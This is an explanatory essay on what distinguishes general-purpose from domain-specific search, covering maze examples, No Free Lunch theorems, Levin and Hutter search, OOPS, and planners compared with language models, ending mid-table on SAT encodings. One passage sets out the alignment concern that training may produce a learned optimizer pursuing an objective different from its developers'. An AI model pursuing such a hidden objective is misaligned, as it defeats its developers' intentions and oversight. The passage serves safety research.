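# What makes a search process general-purpose rather than domain-specific

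## What is a search process, and what would make one general-purpose?

In computer science and artificial intelligence, a search process is a procedure that looks through a space of possible solutions for one that satisfies a goal or scores well on an objective. For example, a navigation app searches for a route, and a chess program searches for a move. A domain-specific solver handles a single kind of problem because its programmers wrote knowledge of that problem into the code. A general-purpose search process handles many kinds of problem and takes both the problem and the goal as inputs. Researchers broadly agree on this distinction, but they disagree about how many kinds of problem count as "many" and whether the number of kinds is the right thing to look at.

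The textbook section *Problem Solving as Search* explains that search is needed because someone facing a problem usually has only a description that lets them recognize a solution, but no algorithm for producing one.

### The terms, on a small maze

Take a maze of nine cells, with the task of getting from A to I.

```
+---+---+---+
| A   B   C |
+   +   +   +
| D | E | F |
+   +---+---+
| G   H   I |
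+---+---+---+
```

The search space is everything the process might consider, here all the paths that start at A. A single path is a candidate. The objective is the rule for judging candidates. Here, a path must end at I, and among the paths that do, fewer moves are better. Only A-D-G-H-I reaches I without doubling back. A heuristic is a rule or estimate that steers the search towards promising candidates, such as "prefer cells closer to I in a straight line". Heuristics can mislead. This one steers the search towards F, which is beside I, and E, which touches I at a corner, but both are dead ends. The maze is one instance of a problem class, here all mazes.

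Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 3.1*, list the parts of such a problem more formally: a set of states, one or more start states, a set of actions, a function that gives the state after each action, a test for goal states, and a criterion for how good a solution has to be. Very different tasks can be described this way. In one of their exercises, a robot cleans two rooms. A state records where the robot is and whether each room is dirty, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, and the goal is any state with both rooms clean. Like the maze, the cleaning task can be represented as a graph, with states as nodes and actions as the arrows between them.

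A table can solve the maze by listing a direction for each of the eight cells other than the goal, I: from A go down, from B go left, and so on. Each move takes one lookup and no search. But if the goal moves to F, only the row for E still gives the right direction. If the goal stays at I and the wall between F and I is removed, a traveller at F is one step from the goal, though following the table still takes seven.

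By contrast, the path-finder in *A Generic Searching Algorithm* takes three inputs: a graph, a start node, and a goal function that returns true or false for any node. The procedure keeps a collection of unfinished paths, called the frontier, which at first holds only the start node. It removes a path from the frontier and applies the goal function to the path's last node. If the result is true, it returns the path. If not, it extends the path to each neighbour of that node, adds the resulting paths to the frontier, and repeats. If the frontier becomes empty, there is no solution. If the procedure always removes the oldest path and never revisits a cell already on that path, the ninth path it removes solves this maze. With F as the goal, the same code returns A-B-C-F. It can also find a driving route through a road network, because nothing in the code is specific to mazes.

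*Searching State Space*, a set of course notes, describes exhaustive search of a graph as general-purpose only if the graph is finite and the amount of computation doesn't matter. It usually does matter, since the number of paths can grow exponentially with their length. Someone also has to turn the problem into a graph, which for some problems takes most of the effort.

### Where the question comes from

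The textbook chapter *GPS* recounts that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver in 1957, hoping to create a single program that could solve any problem given a suitable description.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, lectured on generality when he received the Turing Award in 1971. *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), a draft from that August, calls for a machine that can "tackle any problem doable by a human". McCarthy never published the lecture. In 1986 he wrote a new text, also titled *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, in which he judged the problem "almost as unsolved as ever". A small addition to the idea of a program often meant rewriting it from the data structures up, and small changes to a search strategy were even harder to make without a rewrite. No one knew how to build a database of common-sense facts that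 any program could use.

McCarthy saw domain-independent problem-solving methods as one of several kinds of generality, and thought the key problem was finding a language for general facts. In McCarthy's canning example, some rule-based programs can apply the rule "a sealed container is sterile if all the bacteria in it are dead" only by naming the bacteria one at a time. Such a program will never come up with the idea of heating the sealed can, however long it searches, because its notation provides no way to reason about all the bacteria at once. Explaining what makes search general-purpose would therefore leave much of McCarthy's question about generality unanswered.

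Early AI programs tended to fail on cases their programmers had not foreseen. In *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, Geffner (2018) describes how this led to an impasse in the 1980s, after which research moved towards algorithms for well-defined mathematical tasks. One result was the solver, a program that takes any instance of a given formal model, such as any logical formula of a certain shape, and computes the answer. Geffner calls solvers general because they must deal with *any* problem that fits the model. This notion of generality is precise, but it is always relative to a model that somebody chose beforehand.

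Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is concerned with search because training might produce a neural network that runs a search of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of outputs, plans or similar elements for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Training selects networks for their results, so if a network learns to search, its objective could differ from the one its developers trained it on. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world, so the generality of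 a learned search matters for safety.

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) proposes that a general-purpose search process takes in a problem or goal from "a fairly broad range" and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It doesn't have to solve every problem, which would be computationally infeasible. Its key property is that it is retargetable, meaning the same machinery will pursue a different goal if given one. The definition doesn't specify how broad the range has to be.

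### What "Searching for Search" adds

*Searching for Search*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, objects that Hubinger and colleagues define optimization in terms of search when nobody has a clear idea of what search covers. Familiar search algorithms generate candidates, evaluate them and refine them, but people often do something else. A chess player, for example, looks for threats. A threat is a constraint that every successful plan has to deal with, so finding one rules out a large part of the space of possible plans in a single step.

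The post measures optimization in bits, so picking one solution from 2^N candidates takes N bits. Some of those bits come from testing candidates, and others come from compressing the space before testing starts. For example, master chess players remember a common arrangement of pawns as a single unit, which leaves fewer things to keep track of. Their advantage over novices disappears when the pieces are placed at random.

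From this, *Searching for Search* draws two requirements for general-purpose search. The first is that the procedure must take its target as an input. In the eight-row table, by contrast, the goal I is implicit. In A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, the target is a location. In Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs, it is a function that evaluates positions. In both, a programmer can change the target without changing the rest of the algorithm.

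The other requirement is harder to meet. The process must simplify the problem at runtime, by finding features of that particular problem to exploit, and must divide it into more manageable subproblems. If a programmer studies the problem in advance and writes the simplification into the code, the programmer has done part of the search. Some simplifications carry over from one goal to another. For example, almost any plan for a long-distance trip involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination. A process that finds such constraints can reuse them for the next goal.

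The case for the runtime requirement is based on how humans seem to solve problems. The post reports no experiment supporting it and describes itself as a loose collection of thoughts and confusions. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows what form the target takes for search inside a trained network.

### Five criteria and five test cases

Proposals for separating general-purpose search from specialized solving come down to five criteria:

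- Reuse across unrelated problems requires that the same procedure, unchanged, solve problems from classes that have little in common.
- The range of statable goals is the variety of goals that a user can express in the input at all.
- Success at novel goals means reaching goals that neither the makers of the process nor its training anticipated.
- Recursive decomposition means that the process splits a problem into subproblems and applies itself to each of them.
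- The criterion of more computation on harder instances asks whether the process works longer when the instance is harder, and solves more as a result.

Helmert (2019), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three ways to solve a concrete AI problem such as backgammon: write an algorithm by hand, describe the problem to a general solver, or learn the algorithm from experience. We apply the criteria to the five cases below, which include at least one of each.

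- Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time and never a larger disc onto a smaller one. A short hand-written program solves it for any number of discs: it moves all but the largest out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it by the same method.
- Breadth-first search is the path-finder above with one choice settled. It always extends the path that has waited longest in the frontier, which means, as *Uninformed Search Strategies* explains, that it generates paths in order of their number of steps, and it accepts any graph.
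- A domain-independent planner takes a formal description of states, actions and a goal, and computes a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It also derives its own heuristic from that description.
- Levin search runs all possible programs in a time-sharing scheme until one of them produces a solution that passes a check.
- A network that learns in context adapts to a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Hubinger and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which recurrent networks learned optimization algorithms of their own.

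### Behaviour and mechanism

Suppose we extend the route table for the maze to cover every start and every goal. It now has 9 × 8 = 72 rows and takes the goal as an input. A tester who may only ask for routes through this one maze cannot distinguish the table from the path-finder, since both give the same answer to every question. To tell them apart, the tester has to change the maze or examine how each one produces its answers.

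The criteria divide in the same way. Reuse and success at novel goals concern behaviour, so a tester can check them from inputs and outputs alone. The range of goals a user can state also belongs in this group, although one can often determine it from the input format without running anything. Recursive decomposition concerns internal mechanism. Extra computation on harder instances involves both, because a tester can time the process from outside but must examine its internals to see whether it spent the extra time on search.

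Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system is an optimizer depends entirely on the algorithm it runs, but johnswentworth's definition is behavioural. Under that definition, an observer checks that the search works by evaluating a plan's consequences, but the search process itself need not evaluate them internally.

Oliver Sourbut, commenting on johnswentworth's post, objects that the behavioural definition is too broad. Matrix inversion can take any of a large family of line-fitting problems and return the optimal answer, but it calculates that answer by formula, without comparing possible answers. Sourbut would reserve "search" for procedures that make such comparisons. The objection has force, though "fairly broad range" may already exclude matrix inversion, as Sourbut allows. The phrase is too vague to settle the question.

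Behavioural definitions cause a similar problem when researchers apply them to the inside of a network. *Searching for Search* considers Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system as a process that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances. The definition suits an agent acting on its surroundings, but inside a network it also seems to fit an image classifier, which narrows a huge variety of noisy pictures to one label. Alignment researchers don't worry about that kind of optimization.

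Criteria about mechanism avoid these cases, but they are much harder to check. Reading the code is enough for a hand-written program, but for a trained network researchers often use probes, which are small models used to detect a concept in the network's internal activity. *Searching for Search* discusses probes that detected "king safety" in the chess program AlphaZero. The probe might have detected something correlated with king safety, such as the number of pieces on the board, and even a correct reading would not show that the network uses the concept to choose moves. Failing to detect something is also weak evidence that it is absent, because a network could be proposing and comparing candidates in a format that the probe cannot detect.

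## Can one procedure solve every problem well?

The most ambitious kind of general-purpose search would be one procedure that solves every problem nearly as fast as a solver built for that problem. The No Free Lunch theorems imply that, on average over all possible problems, no search does better than looking in random places. Yet in 1973 Leonid Levin published a short procedure that solves any problem whose answers a program can check, and takes only a constant factor longer than the best specialized solver. These results seem to conflict, but both are theorems, so the conflict must come from their assumptions.

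### The No Free Lunch theorems

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, treat a problem as a black box containing a function that gives each of a finite number of points a value, such as a cost. A search picks a point, receives its value, and uses the values received so far to pick the next point. It gets no other information and never picks the same point twice. Wolpert and Macready count only the points evaluated, so their results don't account for computing time.

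Under these rules, every search provably has the same average performance over all possible functions. This holds for any measure of performance that depends only on the values the search finds, such as the lowest value after ten evaluations. Hill climbing, which moves to the best neighbouring point, finds a function's maximum no sooner on average than hill descending, which moves to the worst. If a search beats random search on some functions, it must do worse than random search on average over the rest.

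Suppose a search has evaluated a function at ten points. Among all the functions that agree with those ten values, every possible value occurs equally often at any point not yet visited. The ten values therefore give no information about where to look next.

A search over three points, P, Q and R, one of which is the target, shows how the theorem works and how it fails. The table gives the number of checks needed to find the target.

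| Order of looking | Target at P | Target at Q | Target at R | Average over all three | Average if never at R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| P, R, Q | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| R, P, Q | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

If all three placements are equally likely, every order takes 2 looks on average. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the general average for N points and n targets as (N + 1)/(n + 1), which here is 4/2. But if the target is never at R, leaving R until last saves looks, and the order that starts with R is the worst of the three.

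The set lost a property called closure under permutation. A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's values among the points always gives another function in the set. The three placements form a closed set. Without the placement at R, the set is no longer closed, because swapping the values at Q and R turns "target at Q" into "target at R", which is not in the set.

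In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved a sharper theorem. When all functions in a set are equally likely, all non-repeating black-box searches perform equally on it, by every measure, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint extended this to unequal probabilities, where the searches perform equally if and only if any two functions that are permutations of each other have the same probability.

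### How common are closed sets?

In an earlier paper, Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted the closed sets. Take Boolean functions on 8 points, which assign a 0 or a 1 to each point. There are 2^8 = 256 such functions, and so 2^256 − 1 non-empty sets of them. Shuffling can turn a function into any other function with the same number of ones, and into no others. A closed set must therefore contain all the functions with a given number of ones, or none of them. The number of ones runs from 0 to 8, which leaves nine all-or-nothing choices and 2^9 − 1 = 511 non-empty closed sets. As a fraction of all non-empty sets, that is about 4.4 × 10^-75. (Igel and Toussaint print a figure below 10^-170, but their own formula gives this one.)

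Problem classes aren't chosen at random, though, so the few closed sets might happen to be the ones that matter. Igel and Toussaint raise this worry themselves and answer that in most real problems some points are neighbours and others aren't, and the values reflect that structure in some way.

A very mild assumption is enough to keep the theorem from applying. For example, a class of maps of a hilly region might give each square a height and limit how much adjacent squares can differ. If that limit is smaller than the largest peak-to-valley drop on any single map, shuffling that map's heights so that the peak lies next to the valley breaks the limit, so the class isn't closed under shuffling. A limit on the number of local minima, which are points lower than all their neighbours, has the same effect if it excludes the most rugged functions possible.

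### A small escape

Showing that the theorem doesn't apply to a set of problems establishes little about which search to use. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, point out that if a set isn't closed, it follows only that some two searches differ by some measure, not how much they differ or which is better. *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) gives the example of functions of many variables that are sums of terms with two variables each. The paper shows that this class isn't closed by giving a function on six bits that leaves the class when its values are shuffled, but it calls the resulting conclusion "rather weak".

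A problem's structure helps a search only if someone knows what it is and the algorithm reflects it. Wolpert and Macready showed that all algorithms still perform equally well when averaged over all the kinds of structure a problem class could have. So, as they pointed out, a favourite algorithm won't necessarily do well on real problems just because those problems have structure. In the three-point example, knowing that *some* point never holds the target is useless without knowing which.

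When nothing is known about a problem, Marshall and Hinton recommend comparing a search against plain enumeration, which tries every point once in an arbitrary order. They argue that beating enumeration on one set of problems is no reason to expect a search to win on another set whose relation to the first is unknown. Success on a few benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of generality unless there is also an argument connecting those benchmarks to other problems.

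Simplicity may provide such an argument. Perhaps real problems tend to have simple patterns, and a general search can rely on that without favouring any particular domain. In machine learning, where similar No Free Lunch theorems hold, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues along these lines that real-world learning problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks have biases that suit it. On this view, the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems actually occur.

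The argument works less well for search. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) dropped the assumption that all functions are equally likely and made simpler functions more likely. They gave each function f a probability proportional to 2^(−K(f)), where K(f), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A function one bit simpler is therefore twice as likely. Some searches outperform others under this distribution, but for any search, the expected number of looks needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of points.

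The difficulty comes from needle-in-a-haystack functions, which are 0 everywhere except at one point, where they are 1. They are hard to search because each 0 rules out only the point just checked. With a million points, finding the needle takes about 500,000 checks on average. Yet these functions are simple to describe, needing about 20 bits for the needle's position and a few more for the format. A random Boolean function on a million points needs about a million bits, so a preference for simplicity removes the random functions but keeps many needle functions.

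Everitt and colleagues caution against reading their result too pessimistically. The proportion of points a search has to visit could in principle be as small as 2^(−100), and it can differ greatly between searches. Still, a general preference for simple patterns, however natural as an assumption about the world, does not guarantee that a general-purpose search will be efficient.

All of this applies only to black-box search. The path-finder from the maze has more information, since its input shows which cells connect. Wolpert and Macready exclude some methods for a similar reason, such as branch and bound, which evaluates partial solutions to discard whole groups of candidates. A planner that computes heuristics from a problem description also uses information that no black-box search receives.

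### Levin search, step by step

Levin's procedure needs a problem with a quick check. Factoring is an example: finding two numbers whose product is a given large number is hard, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. The procedure has to share its time among the candidate programs, because some never stop and there is no general way to tell which. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets out a version for an ordinary computer that runs one program at a time:

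1. Set a total budget T of 2 steps.
2. Run every program whose length l is at most log2(T) bits, for T × 2^(−l) steps each. A program one bit longer gets half as much time.
3. Check whatever the programs output. If an output passes, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise double T and go back to step 2.

With a budget of 1,024 steps, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. The shares never add up to more than the budget, as long as no program is the beginning of another. Each round repeats the work of the previous ones, but because the budget doubles each time, all the earlier rounds together take fewer steps than the latest one.

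Suppose that some program A solves the problem, with a length of l(A) bits and a running time of T_A steps, including the check. The procedure doesn't need to know which program this is. It will reach a budget at which A's share is long enough for A to finish. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, write the resulting bound as

T_U ≤ 2^l(A) × T_A

where T_U is the time the universal search takes. The one-program-at-a-time version adds roughly another factor of two.

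For a 20-bit solver that takes 1,000 steps, the total is 2^20 × 1,000, or about 10^9 steps. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would need about a second. For a 100-bit solver with the same running time, the total is about 10^33 steps, which would take the same computer about 40 million billion years. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and most useful programs are far longer.

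The factor 2^l(A) depends on the solver A and is the same for every instance of the problem. If A can factor numbers of any size, Levin search is slower than A by the same multiple for a ten-digit number as for a thousand-digit one. Computer scientists often ignore constant factors when they study how an algorithm's running time grows with input size, and by that standard Levin search is optimal. It also comes within a constant factor of any other universal search, because that search is itself a program on the list.

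*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) applies the same argument to a much cruder schedule. The first program gets every second step, the second program gets every second step of those that remain, and so on, so programs far down the list get very few steps. This schedule is still slower than a better-organized universal search by at most a constant factor, because that search is itself one of the programs on the list. The constant is large, and Hutter advises against using the crude version in practice.

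### Hutter's algorithm

Hutter's own algorithm replaces the multiplying factor with a much smaller one. Its input is a precise specification of the problem, which can be a slow program that is known to be correct. It then does three things at once:

- With 10% of its time, it goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program p gives the same answers as the specification, and does so within a stated time limit.
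- With another 10%, it calculates these time limits for the input at hand and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
- With the remaining 80%, it runs the program that currently has the lowest limit, restarting with twice as many steps whenever the program fails to finish.

If t_p(x) is the proven time limit of program p on input x, the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p

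with constants d_p and c_p that don't depend on x. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2n^3 steps, and mathematicians know methods whose time grows as n^2.81 or slower. If a still faster method exists, along with a proof that it works and a time limit that is quick to compute, Hutter's algorithm runs at most about five times slower than that method on large enough matrices, even though nobody has discovered it. Levin search is a poor fit here, since checking a matrix product by the obvious method means multiplying the matrices again.

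The drawback is the size of c_p, which is at least roughly 40 × 2^(L+1) steps for a proof of L bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, the length of a longish sentence, that is more than 10^302 steps. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* quotes Levin's own joke about such large constants: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." The algorithm takes these steps only once per problem, not once per unit of running time, but no computer could complete them.

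The requirement for proofs also excludes programs that work well but that nobody can prove correct, and Hutter accepts that the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. But none of this shows that general search must take so much computation. *The program is still there* (2026) stresses that Hutter's bound is an upper bound on the computation the best algorithm needs and sets no minimum for other methods.

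### How experience lowers the factor

Levin search and Hutter's algorithm start from scratch every time, so solving earlier problems doesn't make them faster on later ones. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, saw in 1985 that this was wasteful. As Chedid recounts, he proposed storing earlier solutions so that new programs could refer to them by name.

Reusing code reduces the factor exponentially in the number of bits removed from the solver. Suppose 70 bits of a 100-bit solver are a subroutine that the search has already found for another problem. If a 10-bit name can stand in for the subroutine, the solver shrinks to 40 bits and the factor drops from about 10^30 to about 10^12, which is still a lot of computation but is possible.

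Schmidhuber built the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) on this principle. It solves tasks in sequence and keeps each successful program in storage that later programs can read, copy and call but can't overwrite. For each new task, it spends half its time on programs that continue the most recent successful one and the other half on fresh programs. A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it, which redirects the rest of the search while the program runs.

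The main experiment used Towers of Hanoi, the disc puzzle from the five test cases. OOPS had to find one program that solves the puzzle for every number of discs up to 30. With 30 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^30 − 1 moves, more than a billion. Searching through move sequences of that length is infeasible, but the program that generates the solution is short.

At first, OOPS could not get past three discs of the Tower of Hanoi, even after a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier task, writing n ones followed by n twos, for n up to 30. Like the Hanoi solution, the general solution to this task is a program that calls itself. OOPS found it in about a third of a day and a general Hanoi solver within roughly three more days, completing all 60 tasks in four days.

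The Hanoi solver has ten instructions. The first three raise the probabilities of the instructions that made up the earlier solver, and the other seven solve the puzzle. It never calls the earlier solver, which would not help move discs. In effect, the earlier task had made OOPS more likely to generate recursive programs.

Schmidhuber's reported speed-up of "1000 or so" comes from the programs' probabilities, not a timed comparison. The ten-instruction program had a probability of about 9.3 × 10^-11. Without the earlier task, the seven working instructions would have had a probability of about 4.5 × 10^-14, which corresponds to several years of search.

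The search procedure could be applied to any task whose solutions can be checked, but Schmidhuber gave it a good deal of help. Five of the 73 initial instructions were specific to the two tasks. One moved a disc from the source peg to the destination peg, and two swapped the roles of pegs, which are the operations the recursive solution needs. The input already represented the pegs and the number of discs as separate symbols. Schmidhuber also raised the probabilities of instructions that led to the task-specific ones, and chose the training task in the hope that it would teach recursion.

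Schmidhuber is open about all this and says his aim is to illustrate how the method works. He also calculates what happens if a programmer, using hindsight, deletes every instruction except the seven in the working part of the solver. The probability of that part then rises from about 9 × 10^-14 to 1.2 × 10^-6, and OOPS could solve the ten-disc puzzle in under an hour with no training. This is a gain of about 24 bits, compared with 10 or 11 from the training task. The programmer's knowledge would therefore have helped more than the system's experience, but the reduced language could no longer express other programs.

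### Speed as information

Achille and Soatto turn this way of counting into a general theory and apply it to language models that reason step by step. They start by measuring time for systems that make random choices, dividing the number of steps in a successful sequence by the probability that the system produces that sequence. This prevents lucky guesses from counting as fast solutions. If a program guesses the first 10 bits of a password and tries all the possibilities for the rest, its successful runs are about 1,000 times shorter than a full search but also about 1,000 times rarer, so its measured time is about the same.

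The Levin tree search algorithm attains this measure to within a small constant factor. It explores a tree of partial solutions and always extends the one with the lowest ratio of depth to probability. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses it to search through chains of reasoning, guided by the probabilities of possible next steps. If a solution is five steps deep and each correct step has a probability of 0.5, the ratio is 5/0.5⁵, or 160. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the ratio falls to about 8.5.

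A probability can also be written as a length in bits, by taking its negative logarithm in base 2. A solution with probability 1/1,024 has a length of 10 bits, and the search time is 2^10 times the number of steps. Making a solution shorter by some number of bits therefore makes the search exponentially faster. If D is the data the system has learned from, Achille and Soatto obtain

log2(speed-up) = l(h) − l(h | D)

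where l(h) is the length of the solution before learning and l(h | D) its length afterwards. The right-hand side is the algorithmic information that the data and the solution share. Ten useful bits in a hint make the search about a thousand times faster, and by the same count the ones-and-twos task gave OOPS its 10 or 11 bits about the Hanoi solver.

Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the equation follows from the definition of time by simple algebra. The harder question is how much shared information exists. They show that, if tasks come independently from some fixed process, the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the length of the shortest description of that process. If that description is 30 bits long, training can speed a system up by a factor of at most about a billion, however much data it has.

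This means that under the simplicity assumption Everitt and colleagues studied, past tasks contain almost nothing that helps with the next one, because a rule that merely favours simple programs can be written in a few lines. Experience can keep helping only if the world contains an endless supply of reusable facts. Achille and Soatto assume that human-generated data contains such a supply, based on measurements showing that the information shared by two halves of a text keeps growing as the text gets longer.

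Achille and Soatto also consider what happens when a system isn't penalized for the time it takes. A chess program could then examine every possible continuation of the game and choose the best move without learning anything about chess. More generally, such a system can get perfect scores on any checkable task by brute force. They call this the savant regime, and warn that models could drift towards it as they grow and use more computation, scoring higher with less and less insight.

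Achille and Soatto deduce this warning from theory and report no trained model that has reached this regime. Real systems also have limited time and computation. But the argument shows that you can't tell from a score alone whether a system has learned something reusable or has tried everything. They recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation instead.

### Why the two results don't conflict

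The theorems make different comparisons and charge for different things.

| | No Free Lunch | Levin search |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | Values of the points tried so far | A check on answers, and any description of the instance |
| Comparison | Any two searches, on average over a closed set of functions | One search with the best solver for each problem |
| Cost counted | Distinct looks | All computing steps |
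| Left out of account | Computing time | The size of the factor 2^l(A) |

When a search has to find a needle among a million points with no information about its position, every non-repeating method takes about 500,000 looks on average. Levin search could find a program that simply prints the needle's position, which would run extremely fast. But most positions among a million have no description much shorter than 20 bits, and there are 2^20, or about a million, descriptions of that length to try. Levin search's guarantee therefore holds but offers no improvement over checking every point, which is consistent with the limit on non-repeating searches.

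Levin search has a real advantage only when a short program solves the problem quickly. Most functions in the No Free Lunch average have no such program because they have no pattern for it to use. Problems such as Towers of Hanoi do have such a program, so the No Free Lunch average is irrelevant to them, and the obstacle is the time it takes to find the program.

### Reach and cost

The two results require distinguishing two properties that the word "general" conflates. The *reach* of a search process is the set of problems it would solve with unlimited time. Its *resource use* is the time or other resources it uses on them.

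Wide reach is easy to achieve. Levin search has only four short steps, and it reaches every problem that has a checkable answer and a program that finds it. If reach were the criterion, Levin search would have fully answered in 1973 what makes search general-purpose, even though nobody could use it.

With a limited budget, Levin search can reliably find only short programs. Given 10^12 steps, it can count on finding a 1,000-step solver only if the solver has about 30 bits or fewer. A computer a thousand times faster raises that limit by only 10 bits. Schmidhuber estimates that OOPS running on a computer with the mass of the sun might, in one minute, find an additional program of 200 bits that takes 10^20 steps to run. He expects searches for additional 300-bit programs to fail for centuries to come, because the speed of light limits how fast a computer could gather more mass.

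A useful criterion for general-purpose search therefore has to measure how wide a range of problems a process can solve with a practical amount of computation, and how much computation it needs compared with a specialized process on the same problems. It should also record who supplied the information that made the search practical. A process that extracts this information from earlier tasks, or from the description of the new one, narrows the search itself instead of relying on a programmer to supply the right seven instructions in advance.

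## Does reuse across unrelated problems show generality?

People who call a program general usually mean that it solves several kinds of problem without anyone changing it. The path-finder from the maze is general by this criterion. The criterion is easy to apply without examining how a process works, but a process can also meet it in ways that few people would want to count as generality.

### Solvers and learners

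Geffner contrasts solvers, such as planners, with learners, such as neural networks. A solver needs no training but has to deliberate over every problem. A learner acquires its behaviour from data or experience. Its training is slow, but once trained it answers quickly. It can handle a new problem only if it has experience with related ones.

Learning programs and planners have both played Atari video games, with comparable results. DQN, a network that learns by playing, needed a lot of data and training time, but then reacted almost instantly. IW(1), a planner, needed no training but searched for about half a second before each move. IW(1) is a breadth-first search that discards any state that doesn't make some feature true for the first time in the search. In one version, the features are the 256 possible values of each of the console's 128 bytes of memory, for a total of 128 × 256 = 32,768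 features. Each state the search keeps uses up at least one feature, so it keeps at most 32,768 states, although the memory has 2^1024 possible contents.

The same algorithm works on ordinary planning problems, so the discarding rule isn't specific to Atari. Geffner concludes that solvers are general in a way that learners can't be, "provided a suitable representation of the problems". He also thinks a solver should not only accept every problem that fits the model but exploit each problem's structure, so that it performs nearly as well in any one domain as a program written for that domain.

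### What has changed since 2018

When Geffner wrote this in 2018, neural networks took inputs of a fixed size. This works for chess and Go, where the board size is fixed, but not for Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking any number of blocks. Geffner inferred that learners could not emulate solvers even within a single domain. Large language models have mostly removed this obstacle. They accept text of any length up to a large limit, so they can take the same problem file as a planner.

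For several years, language models had little success at planning. As late as July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine of them with the planner Fast Downward in five domains and concluded that they needed a planner's help to perform consistently. Results from newer models have overturned that conclusion. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared models and planners on 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes per task.

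The table shows how many tasks three planners and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved. The last column gives the results when random strings replace all the names in the problem files, which removes clues from words like "truck" or "drive". The planners' results don't depend on names.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
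| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 31 | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (360) | 204 | 227 | 234 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, solved none of these tasks, but a learner can now do a solver's job in these domains, at least when any valid plan is acceptable. The models need clusters of specialized chips, while the planners run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds. A language model also isn't guaranteed to find a plan whenever one exists.

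Geffner's other claim, that learners need experience of related problems, is harder to assess. The tasks were new, but they came from existing domains that were probably described in Gemini's training data. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, even with random names, but it never identified the other four. With random names it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition accounted for most of its success, the drop should have been far larger in the domains it didn't identify. This is decent evidence against simple recall, although a model can recognize a puzzle without writing that it has.

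In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and rebuilt the stacks from there, which is a standard trick for that puzzle but useless for most others. But Corrêa and colleagues also found more general problem-solving techniques in its reasoning.

### Who does the work in a translation?

Meeting Geffner's condition about a suitable representation can take a lot of work that is easy to overlook. The clearest case is the satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, which takes a logical formula and looks for true or false values for the variables that make the whole formula true. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that any instance of a problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, can be quickly translated into such a formula. (Levin's result appeared in the same 1973 paper as his universal search.) An unchanged SAT solver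 can therefore schedule exams, check circuits and colour maps.

A graph has three nodes, X, Y and Z, with one edge from X to Y and one from Y to Z. The task is to colour each node red or blue so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. The variable x is true if X is red and false if X is blue, and y and z describe Y and Z in the same way.

| Requirement | What goes into the formula |
|---|---|
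| X and Y differ | (x or y) and (not x or not y) |
| Y and Z differ | (y or z) and (not y or not z) |

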